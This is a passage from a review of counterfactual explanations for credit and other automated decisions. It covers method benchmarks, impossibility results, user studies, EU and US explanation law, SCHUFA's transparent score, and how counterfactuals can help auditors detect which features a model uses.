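| CoGS | 0.98 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
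| CFVAE | 1.00 | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |

CFVAE's counterfactuals are by far the closest to real cases and the furthest from the original input. Of the methods in the table, Wachter and colleagues' makes the smallest changes but fails for 30% of people. CoGS changes the fewest columns. Most methods used the settings from their original papers, so tuning might change the rankings.

Run times vary even more. On COMPAS, Wachter and colleagues' method took 0.9 seconds for 50 people with the linear model and 40 seconds with the neural network, although Ahmed and colleagues describe it as consistently taking less than a second. PROBE, another robust method, went from 16 to 675 seconds. Feature Tweak, which works on random forests, was the slowest. It needed about 14 minutes per person on Credit, too long for a bank to give instant answers on a website. These times cover only the search, so they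 understate the total time that methods that train a generator beforehand, such as CFVAE, need for small jobs.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested seven robust methods after a shift in the data. They trained one model on German credit data and another on a related dataset, South German credit, and measured the share of cases in which a change worked under both. With linear models, this share was 0.98 or higher for most of the methods. With neural networks, validity fell from 0.90 under the first model to 0.68 under both for ROAR, from 1.00 to 0.76 for RBR and from 0.60 to 0.34 for PROBE. Only LARR stayed at 1.00, but it found no valid counterfactuals for the neural network on COMPAS.

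### CEL: 14 methods on 18 datasets

*CEL*, published in July 2026, covers fewer methods but more datasets. It uses five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. All methods share the same trained models and the same density model to measure plausibility.

Again, no method came first on every measure. CADEX, which adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, found the closest counterfactuals, but they were less realistic. DiCE changed the fewest features. CCHVAE and PPCEF, which both use generative models, had near-perfect validity and high plausibility. CCHVAE took 12 seconds on average, while CEGP, which steers the search towards typical cases, took 474 seconds.

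PPCEF had an advantage on plausibility because it generates counterfactuals with the same type of density model that *CEL* uses to score them. Furman and Zięba worked on both PPCEF and the benchmark.

*CEL* also tested methods that give one piece of advice to a whole group. GLANCE achieved high validity. T-CREx rarely worked, but when it did, its counterfactuals were closer and more plausible, so its good averages describe only a small share of the cases. The main results don't report coverage. They also average each method's scores over a logistic regression and a neural network, which could hide a failure like CFVAE's, whose scores of 1.00 and 0.38 would average to 0.69.

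When no method is best on every score, Stefanowski suggests running several on the same case and discarding any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The user then picks the remaining counterfactual closest to a hypothetical one with the best value on every score.

This procedure is only as good as the scores it uses. Raising our applicant's income by 11 thousand changes one feature, and so does cutting their debt by 5.5 thousand. The income option has the smaller distance and the higher log-likelihood, so the procedure discards the debt option. But if the applicant can repay debt and can't earn more, the debt option was the only useful one.

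### Requirements that cannot all be met

Better search methods may remove some of these trade-offs, but certain requirements conflict as a matter of logic. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, set out nine requirements and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. One combination consists of:

- **Success:** every case gets at least one explanation.
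- **Novelty:** the explanation contains only values that the person doesn't have now.
- **Strong validity:** everyone with those values gets a different decision, whatever their other features.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who have either a guarantor or another loan, but not both. It refuses an applicant who has neither. "If you had a guarantor" doesn't guarantee approval, because the lender refuses people who have both a guarantor and another loan. "If you had both" fails for the same reason. A guarantee would have to be "if you had a guarantor and still no other loan", but this breaks novelty because the applicant already has no other loan.

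Almost all existing methods do not require strong validity, only that the decision changes when the new values replace the old ones and everything else stays the same. For example, our applicant would be approved with an income of 41, but someone with the same income and a debt of 30 would not.

Another set of requirements that cannot all be met is that every case has an explanation, that the explanation consists of the person's present values, and that any change to those values alters the decision. Our applicant has no such explanation. "Because your income is 30" doesn't qualify, since the bank would also refuse them at 31. Citing all three features doesn't qualify either, since the bank would still refuse them after small changes to all three.

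Amgoud and Cooper call an explanation that names such present values a necessary reason, and one that names new values a sufficient reason. They divide these reasons into five types by whether they cover one case or a whole class and by how much they guarantee. They argue that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because one short statement covers many possible changes. They base this argument on earlier research on people's preference for short explanations, and didn't test the five types on anyone.

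The conflicts between closeness, sparsity and plausibility scores in the benchmarks depend on the data, the model and the method. The proofs don't show that the three must conflict. For our applicant, raising income does at least as well as cutting debt on all three.

### Seven metrics against 167 people

Few researchers check their scores against people's opinions. In a 2021 review of 100 studies of counterfactual methods, Keane and colleagues found that only 21% included an evaluation by users and only 7% used one to compare methods.

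In a study published in March 2026, Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate counterfactuals for predictions about whether a mushroom is edible, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each person rated 12 of the 85 counterfactuals on whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. These five ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

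They compared the ratings with seven metrics. Three were sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data. The others were:

- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **Oracle score:** the probability of the target class under the original model, multiplied by its probability under a second model.
- **Trust score:** the distance to the nearest cases of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest cases of the predicted class. If these distances are 3 and 2, the score is 1.5.
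- **Completeness:** how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

Only the trust score correlated with overall quality (r = 0.31, p = 0.004), and it accounts for about 9% of the variation in quality. All the other correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Even the direction of this correlation is uncertain. People answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so lower numbers meant better ratings. Liedeker and colleagues interpret their correlations as if higher numbers were better, but don't mention reversing the scale. If they didn't reverse it, people preferred counterfactuals with lower trust scores.

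The results also differed by dataset. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness all correlated negatively with some ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), which the researchers interpret as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52), which suggests a preference for fuller explanations. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The researchers note that the obesity model has seven classes and the others have two. Another possible reason is that people can act on advice about their eating habits but can't change a mushroom's features.

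Combining the metrics hardly helped to predict human ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible sets of metrics with five kinds of predictive model, and tested each model on counterfactuals not used to fit it. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. In their detailed example, which predicted satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. That was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so luck probably contributed.

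This is good evidence against using any of these metrics as a substitute for human ratings, but weaker evidence that the metrics are unrelated to what people value. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more. The raters were members of the public, and experts may judge differently.

All the counterfactuals came from one method, which searches near typical cases of the target class. It found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases, and people rated only the valid ones. If these were all fairly close and realistic, the metrics varied too little to explain differences in the ratings. A wider range of counterfactuals, including absurd ones, might have produced stronger correlations.

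### Choosing between two counterfactuals

When people rate explanations, they judge one at a time. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to choose between two ways of getting an imaginary loan approved. In a pilot study, 20 people each made 20 choices. They preferred the closer counterfactual 63.81% of the time and the one that changed fewer features about 69% of the time.

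Guessing would predict 50% of choices, so plain distance had some value. But the figure might be different for ordinary pairs, because in each pair tested, the closer counterfactual was the worse option on a second distance, which the researchers had weighted by how hard each feature is to change. This weighted distance did worse, predicting only 36% of choices, because people disagreed with the researchers and with one another about which features are hard to change.

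The main study therefore estimated personal weights, which represent how hard each person found it to change each feature. A statistical model calculated them from 25 choices that each of 41 people made in an hour-long interview. In a second interview, they chose between the counterfactual that was closest by plain distance and one that was closer by their personal weights. They preferred the personally weighted one 80.2% of the time.

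In the second interview, the interviewer also looked for limits by increasing a person's preferred change until they rejected it. One participant wouldn't accept an income rise of more than 20% because it would require a new job. Rounding the numbers, for example from $5,257.29 to $5,500, didn't affect people's choices.

Choudhury and colleagues combined these findings in a two-stage model that removes every option exceeding a personal limit, then picks the closest remaining option using personal weights. Suppose our applicant won't consider an income above 36. The model drops the 11 thousand raise, although it is closest by plain distance, and leaves the debt cut (1.375) and the extra 3.67 years in the job (1.83). If the applicant gives debt a weight of 1 and years a weight of 0.5, the distances become 1.375 and 0.92, so the model predicts that they will choose the extra years.

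The two-stage model predicted 84.37% of choices. This isn't directly comparable with 63.81%, because the people and the pairs were different. It also comes from only 27 correct predictions out of 32, so the true rate could be from about 68% to 93%, even if the choices were independent. The researchers had used the same interviews to design the model, and they warn that it may fit new people less well. The 80.2% is stronger evidence for personal weights, because the weights came from one interview and the test from another. In both cases, the participants only imagined making these changes.

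### Which qualities satisfy people

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) studied which qualities of counterfactuals are associated with satisfaction. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, they built a dataset called CounterEval, in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. They made some counterfactuals deliberately bad, for example by suggesting that a person change their age. They excluded 10 people for reasons such as failing attention checks.

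In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear regression to these ratings. The seven qualities explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility (whether the suggested actions are realistic) and trust (belief that the changes would bring about the desired result) mattered most. This trust rating is unrelated to the trust score in Liedeker and colleagues' study, which a program calculates from distances. With the other ratings held constant, one more point on either feasibility or trust went with 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. The figure was 0.17 for completeness and almost zero for fairness.

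A person who dislikes an explanation may mark it down on everything, which would make satisfaction easy to predict from the other ratings. The data fit this, since the other five qualities still explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction without feasibility and trust. The study therefore can't show that making an explanation more feasible would make people more satisfied. The researchers also found that raters with medical or machine-learning experience judged differently, but neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the six characteristics they tested.

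The results agree with those of Liedeker and colleagues. People care whether they could make a change and whether it would work, but none of the seven metrics measures what a person is able to do. A program could come closer to measuring this by using each person's own limits, as Choudhury and colleagues did.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect (the CounterEval questionnaire took 42 minutes on average), so researchers have tried using language models as raters. Domnich and colleagues grouped the average human ratings into low, medium and high and asked models to predict the group. GPT-4 reached 63% accuracy without special training, compared with 33% for guessing. After training on part of the data, two Llama 3 models reached 85%, and the larger one reached 81% on counterfactuals it had never seen.

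For the unseen counterfactuals, accuracy was 67% on feasibility and 50% on trust, the two qualities most closely linked to satisfaction. The test set contained only six counterfactuals, so these figures are rough.

Newer models aren't clearly better at judging counterfactuals. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B to judge counterfactuals that other language models had written. All three judges' scores correlated weakly or negatively with people's ratings. The judges also mostly disagreed with one another, and the only significant correlation was between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma on trustworthiness (0.65). They agreed more on explanations in ordinary prose, so success in judging one kind of explanation doesn't carry over to another.

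A judge's instructions can also influence its scores. *iFlip* asked a language model to rate edited texts for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility, and told it whether each edit had changed the prediction. A method with higher validity could therefore get higher ratings even if its edits were no better written. Researchers who use such a judge should compare its ratings with people's ratings of the same kind of counterfactual, and hide the validity result from it unless they want validity to affect the ratings.

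### Whether ratings are the right standard

People can judge whether an explanation is clear and whether they could follow it, but not whether it is true of the model. In CounterEval, a high trust rating means only that people believe the change would work. They might give the invalid advice to cut our applicant's debt to 9 thousand a better rating than the correct advice to cut it to 6.5 thousand, because the cut is smaller. Domnich and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred explanations with several causes to those with one, even when the added causes weren't true.

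People can even rate an explanation lower because it is accurate. In CounterEval, they rate an explanation's fairness by whether it avoids sensitive features. If a lender's model discriminates by gender, "you would have got the loan if you were a man" may be the most important thing to know about the model. But people would probably rate this explanation as unfair and infeasible, so a developer who optimised for ratings would learn to hide such explanations.

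Preferences are a better standard for choosing among counterfactuals already known to work. Only the applicant can say whether repaying a debt or waiting is easier, and a choice between real options shows this more directly than a satisfaction score. A sensible order is to run the model to check that each counterfactual is valid, remove those that require changes the person can't make, and let the person choose from the rest.

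Stefanowski argues that studies with people need more than a satisfaction questionnaire, and recommends pilot studies and extra questions to check the answers. In one study of image classifiers, 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of animals and said which body parts should matter. This let the researchers check whether people favoured explanations that matched their expectations, such as those that highlighted an elephant's trunk. Satisfaction and understanding also don't always increase together. Domnich and colleagues describe one experiment in which counterfactuals increased satisfaction but not people's ability to predict the model's output, and another with roughly the opposite result.

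## What counterfactuals give the people affected by a decision

Wachter and colleagues gave three purposes for explaining a decision to the person affected: helping them understand it, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing what they could change to get a better result. One counterfactual may not serve all three. Suppose the bank's records show our applicant's debt as 12 thousand when it is really 6 thousand. The correct score is 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 − 2.0 = 0.1, so the bank should have approved the loan. The counterfactual "11 thousand more in income" is valid for the faulty record, but it gives the applicant no reason to check the debt. "A debt of 6.5 thousand" would have exposed the mistake, because the applicant already owes less than that.

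### Understanding the decision

People can feel that they understand a model without being able to predict what it will do, so a good experiment measures both the feeling and the ability to predict. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) did this with an imaginary app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units drunk, weight, drinking time, gender and whether the person's stomach was full.

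The 127 participants first predicted the app's verdict on 40 people. After each prediction, they saw the right answer and a message that depended on their group. The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then judged another 40 people without feedback.

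| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals raised participants' accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over the control group (p = 0.003), or about four more correct answers in 80. Based on the spreads reported in the paper, that is a little over half a standard deviation, although Warren and colleagues give the effect size as 0.22. The counterfactual group was not significantly more accurate than the causal group (p = 0.245), but it reported much higher satisfaction (by 0.76 standard deviations) and trust (by 0.88).

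Participants liked counterfactuals far better than causal explanations but did not learn measurably more from them. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals improved participants' accuracy but did not significantly increase their satisfaction or trust. The causal explanation was a weak comparison because it only repeated a number that participants could already see.

Participants also predicted better when they had to consider gender or a full stomach than when they had to consider weight or drinking time. Between the two rounds, they improved only on gender and stomach. All three groups showed this improvement, so it came from practice and not from the counterfactuals. Warren and colleagues suggest that the features may differ because of their number of possible values, since gender had two in the materials and drinking time had 60. They expect people to find "change your credit score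 from bad to good" easier to follow than "raise it from 3.4 to 4.6", but they didn't test this on loans.

Other experiments found no gain in understanding, or even a loss. In an earlier study of a simulated blood-sugar app, described by Warren and colleagues, people who saw contrastive rules said they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which counterfactuals helped people see what to do but did not significantly increase their understanding. They may also have made people worse at predicting the system than those who saw no explanation. The paper suggests that counterfactuals draw people's attention to the features they can change and away from the rest.

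### Ranges instead of single points

A counterfactual usually names one value for each feature, so people have to guess about every other value. If our applicant hears that an income of 41 would be enough, they can't be sure about 43, or about 41 combined with a new job. A region-based counterfactual gives a range for each feature and guarantees approval for every combination within the ranges. For our applicant, one such region is an income of at least 41, a debt of at most 12 and at least one year in the job. An applicant who plans to change employers can see that they would leave the region, but this doesn't mean the bank would refuse them, because an income of 44 would still be enough.

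VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested both kinds of explanation on 252 people. They trained a random forest on loan data with four features and explained its refusals with either points or regions, shown as a table of numbers, a sentence or a diagram. Each participant saw one of the six combinations and answered 12 questions about which change was most likely to bring approval, whether the model would approve a new application, and which feature of an approved application would cause a refusal if it changed slightly.

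People who saw regions got 9.24 of the 12 questions right on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. The type of explanation explained 47% of the variation in scores left over after the other factors in the analysis, which is a very large effect. People who saw regions also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49, and were more satisfied. The effect on trust was small.

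The style of presentation made no detectable difference to understanding, but people answered the questions faster with diagrams (6.0 minutes) than with sentences (8.2 minutes).

The test itself gave regions part of their advantage, because participants could see the explanation while they answered, and a region often contains the answer to "would this application succeed?", which a point cannot. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging applications by how close they seemed to the counterfactual, which is unreliable because a nearby application can still be on the wrong side of the boundary. Real applicants have the same problem, so the test reflects their situation, but it measures how much people can read from an explanation, not how much they learn about the model. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether points helped at all.

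Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, included such a group. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model's prediction. Participants saw either no explanation, a list of feature importances, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual, which gives ranges. The experiment had three parts:

- **With the AI's prediction and the explanation in view**, the interval group estimated the true price more accurately than the group without explanations (coefficient −0.164, p < 0.05). The point group's improvement was not significant (−0.123, p = 0.079).
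- **With neither in view**, participants estimated the price and also guessed what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than another on either task.
- **When they could leave the estimate to the AI**, the interval group did so more often than the group without explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of the house.

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, and coefficients of −0.164 and −0.123 are close, so their results don't establish their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. Relying on the AI more often was sensible in this experiment, where people tended to make larger errors on their own, but doing so would hurt them with a worse model. The task also differs from a refused applicant's, since the participants used the AI's prediction to make their own estimates.

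People in these studies seem to benefit more from an explanation when they can look at it while they answer. The benefit was large in VanNostrand and colleagues' test, where they could; small in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where each explanation appeared only after the prediction; and undetectable in the second part of Röber and colleagues' study. Players of the Alien Zoo game who saw counterfactuals did learn to feed their aliens better, but they had many rounds to practise. A refused applicant usually gets one letter, and will probably learn something from it about their own case but little about how the bank treats other cases.

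Preferences depend on the situation as well. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed six puzzling situations in a smart home or office, such as a locked meeting-room door or blinds that had come only halfway down, to 17 people, who ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual and no explanation. They preferred neither kind overall. On a five-point scale, they rated the language of causal explanations much clearer (4.24 against 2.94) but the content of both kinds about equally useful (3.53 for causal and 3.65 for counterfactual). They preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they could act on them. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and didn't measure whether anyone understood the system better, so the study is useful mainly for suggesting when to offer each kind.

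### Changing the outcome

The most direct test of recourse would give some refused applicants a counterfactual and others a different explanation, then record who reapplied and who succeeded. The experiments above can't show this because they all used imaginary or simulated decisions. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima point out that the field has lacked empirical support for even a basic assumption, that people accept and act on the changes that require the smallest distance.

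The closest substitute is a simulated reapplication. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in four skills, and a logistic regression decided who got an internship. Participants chose courses that would add stars before the student reapplied. They had to help the student get an internship quickly because, in the scenario, the students were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction.

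The explanation was either a counterfactual, which showed one set of star ratings that would have succeeded, or a list of reason codes, which named the three most important skills in order. Neither took account of the course timetable. In half of the tasks, the student could complete the suggested courses in two semesters. In the other half, the suggested courses took three semesters, although one of the seven successful combinations took only two. Each of the 100 participants in the first experiment used both kinds of explanation.

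| Result | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed when the timetable suited the explanation | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it didn't | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 74% | 26% |

The success rates did not differ significantly. With counterfactuals, participants were slightly faster when the timetable suited the explanation but much slower when it didn't. Most copied the counterfactual's recommendations closely, even when the student would have to wait an extra semester. With reason codes, participants had to make their own plan, and they more often took the timetable into account. People who liked counterfactuals praised the exact numbers, but that precision seems to have discouraged them from looking for another way.

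In a further experiment with 102 people, those given two counterfactuals reapplied successfully more often than those given reason codes, but they were still slower when neither counterfactual suited the timetable. Replacing the reason codes with a bar chart of each skill's importance left the success rate about the same, and students needed slightly longer when the timetable was awkward (2.62 semesters against 2.52).

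Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetable to cause this problem, so the experiment shows that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans but not how often they do. Barocas and colleagues had predicted the problem because a lender can't know everything that affects what a person can do. Our applicant might spend two years trying to earn 11 thousand more when their savings would clear 5.5 thousand of debt this month. Offering several counterfactuals, and saying that others exist, should reduce this risk.

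Participants in this experiment also carried out their plans with a few clicks and gave up nothing to do so. Only records of real reapplications could show how many people complete the change, whether the model still approves them by then, and whether they do better than people who received an ordinary refusal letter.

### Contesting a decision under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 generally gives the person affected a right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but neither article mentions counterfactuals.

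In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought Article 15 of the GDPR required only a general description of how the system works, not an explanation of an individual decision. They offered counterfactuals as a way to give people more than the law required. They saw a particular gap in the right to correct inaccurate data. A company didn't have to say which records had influenced a decision, so without a counterfactual to identify at least one of them, a person might have to check tens of thousands of items to find the one that mattered.

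The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since read the law more broadly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her the score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found that this wasn't enough, and another Austrian court then had to work out what the company should disclose.

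An expert appointed by that court recommended disclosing the customer's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the GDPR requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the person an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The Court adds that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

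That last point describes a counterfactual, but the word "could" makes it optional. Nor does the point imply that a counterfactual is enough by itself. If the bank tells our applicant only that 11 thousand more in income would have brought approval, the applicant doesn't learn that the bank also used their debt and their time in the job. An explanation would come much closer to what the Court describes if it listed all three features with their recorded values, showed how each affects the score, and gave a counterfactual for each.

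The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

People who want to contest a decision may also need the counterfactuals that a search for advice leaves out, such as one that changes only their gender.

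The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers rights when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights cover more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR because the processing doesn't have to be fully automated.

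Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that affects them is based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so it may add little for loans. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the right's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, including the definition of "high-risk" on which Article 86 depends.

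Like the GDPR, these laws require an explanation but do not prescribe its form. A counterfactual can be part of the explanation, but the phrases "the logic" and "the main elements" suggest that naming a single change that would have reversed the result is not enough.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

For decades, US lenders have given reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the specific principal reasons, and a lender can't say only that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official commentary, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" is an acceptable reason, even though the applicant doesn't learn from it how much longer would have been enough.

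The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. In the loan model, our applicant scores 1.2 points below average on time in the job, 1.0 below on income and 0.4 below on debt, which are the attributions given at the start. The first reason for the refusal would be time in the job. The closest counterfactual under L1 divided by MAD changes only income, so a bank that sent it instead of the required notice would leave out the main reason.

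A notice that gives the principal reasons and a counterfactual for each would satisfy the present rule and be more useful than the reasons alone. In November 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B on discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose lending programmes, which would leave the duty to give reasons unchanged.

### A score that people can calculate themselves

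Another option is to make the model simple enough to publish. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit reference agency, holds data on more than 68 million people. On 17 March 2026 it replaced a score based on about 250 data attributes with one based on 12 criteria. According to a law firm's client alert on Mondaq, a person gets points for each criterion, for a total between 0 and 999. The criteria include payment problems, the number and age of credit accounts and cards, recent credit enquiries, and the person's age. People can see their data and score in a free account and add up the points themselves.

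SCHUFA, for example, gives 264 points to someone with no recorded payment problems and 100 to someone who has just resolved one. The 100 rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score for people with unresolved problems. From this table, a person who has just resolved a problem can work out that it lowers their score by 164 points, and that they will regain 52 by waiting two years.

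A published score therefore lets people make their own counterfactuals by testing any combination of changes, including ones the company would not have thought to suggest. If our bank published its formula, the applicant could see before changing employers, and without telling the bank, that an income of 41 would not be enough in a new job. They could also find a mistake in any of the three features. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* offers some support for this approach. In its preliminary results, both transparent explanations and counterfactuals helped people see what they could do, but only transparent explanations significantly increased understanding.

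A company that publishes its score gives up its trade secret, and applicants may learn to raise their scores without becoming more reliable. A model with 12 criteria may also predict repayment less accurately than one with 250. Publishing works only for simple models. A lender could publish all the weights of a large neural network, but no customer could use them, and the Court of Justice has said that an algorithm alone is not an adequate explanation.

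SCHUFA's score is only one part of a lending decision. A person can calculate that waiting will add 52 points to their score without knowing whether that is enough for a particular bank, which may have its own threshold and use other data. To find out, they still need a counterfactual from the bank. Several of the score's criteria, such as the age of the oldest credit card, improve only with time, so people who can calculate their score can't always do something to raise it.

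### Whether the rule is fair

A counterfactual shows how to satisfy a rule, but not whether the rule is fair. Suppose our applicant has only one year in the job because they spent the previous five caring for a child. The bank can truthfully say that another 3.67 years would have been enough. This doesn't show whether time in a job helps to predict repayment, or whether the rule puts parents at a disadvantage. It may even suggest that the applicant has to change, rather than the rule. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that research on recourse assumes the applicant must change, and that it leaves demands to change the model to separate work on contesting decisions. In VanNostrand and colleagues' study, participants' written answers also showed that they wanted the explanations to justify the decision.

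Wachter and colleagues reply that people can contest a decision without knowing why the system uses a particular feature. Knowing why income matters may be desirable, but someone who learns that a low income led to the refusal can already object if the bank has the wrong figure.

This reply works for mistakes in the data. It also works in part for unfair rules, because people need to know that the bank uses a feature before they can object to it. Our applicant could learn from the counterfactual that their career break had counted against them, and complain about it. But they would need the bank's repayment records to show that the rule was unjustified, and its decisions on other applicants to show that the rule disadvantaged parents. A published score has the same limitation. SCHUFA's system generally rewards a long credit history, and a young person or a recent immigrant can calculate exactly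 how many points they lose for having a short one, but can't tell from this whether they deserve to lose them.

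## What counterfactuals give auditors

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactuals can help auditors check whether a model treats some groups unfairly. Yadav and colleagues proved that a single counterfactual can replace hundreds of ordinary tests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) advise examiners to ignore the explanations a company supplies and test its decisions instead. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the company, which Yadav and colleagues assume is truthful and Bordt and colleagues assume has reasons to hide its faults.

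### One counterfactual in place of 300 tests

An auditor may start by asking whether a model uses a particular feature at all, such as sex, or a postcode that could stand in for race. Yadav and colleagues make this question exact by considering pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. They call a pair responsive if the model gives its two inputs different decisions. The model uses the feature if at least one responsive pair exists.

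Without explanations, the auditor can draw pairs at random and compare the decisions. The number of pairs needed depends on two quantities that the auditor chooses:

- **ε** is the share of responsive pairs above which the auditor has to detect the feature.
- **δ** is the highest acceptable probability of missing a feature whose share is above ε.

The auditor must also never report a feature that has no responsive pairs. If the share lies between 0 and ε, nothing is guaranteed.

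Random testing needs on the order of (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs, where ε is the share of pairs that are responsive and δ is the chance of missing them all. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 100 × 3.0 = 300 pairs, ignoring constants. Each random pair has a 99% chance of being unresponsive, so the chance that all 300 are unresponsive is 0.99^300, or just under 0.05. A feature that matters in one pair in a thousand would take about 3,000 pairs.

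For a linear model, Yadav and colleagues need only one query, as long as the company returns the closest counterfactual under L2 distance along with the decision. The shortest line from a point to the model's flat decision boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights give the direction of that line. Each feature's change therefore equals its weight multiplied by the same number, so a feature that doesn't change has a weight of zero. The counterfactual has to go slightly past the boundary to get the other decision, but it continues in the same direction, so the ratios between the changes stay the same. This works from any starting point, with zero probability of error.

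Our applicant's closest counterfactual under L2 changes income by +0.79, debt by −1.57 and years in the job by +2.36. These changes are in the same ratio as the weights, 1 : −2 : 3. If the bank's form also recorded shoe size but the formula didn't use it, shoe size wouldn't change.

The auditor can work out the whole decision rule from this one answer. The ratio gives the expression income − 2 × debt + 3 × years, which equals 20 at the counterfactual, so the bank approves anyone for whom it is at least 20. This rule is the original formula multiplied by 10. Yadav and colleagues recognise that companies may object to revealing so much, and suggest that future work could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement about a model without revealing the model.

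### What the proof assumes

The one-query result depends on four assumptions:

- **The model is linear, and the auditor knows this.** If a neural network used sex only for applicants under 25, a counterfactual for a 40-year-old might not change sex at all.
- **The company tells the truth** about both the decision and the counterfactual.
- **The counterfactual is exactly the closest one under L2.** An approximate search can slightly change a feature that the model ignores, which would cause a false alarm.
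- **Every feature can change to any value.** The search can't rule out changes that are unrealistic or that a person couldn't make.

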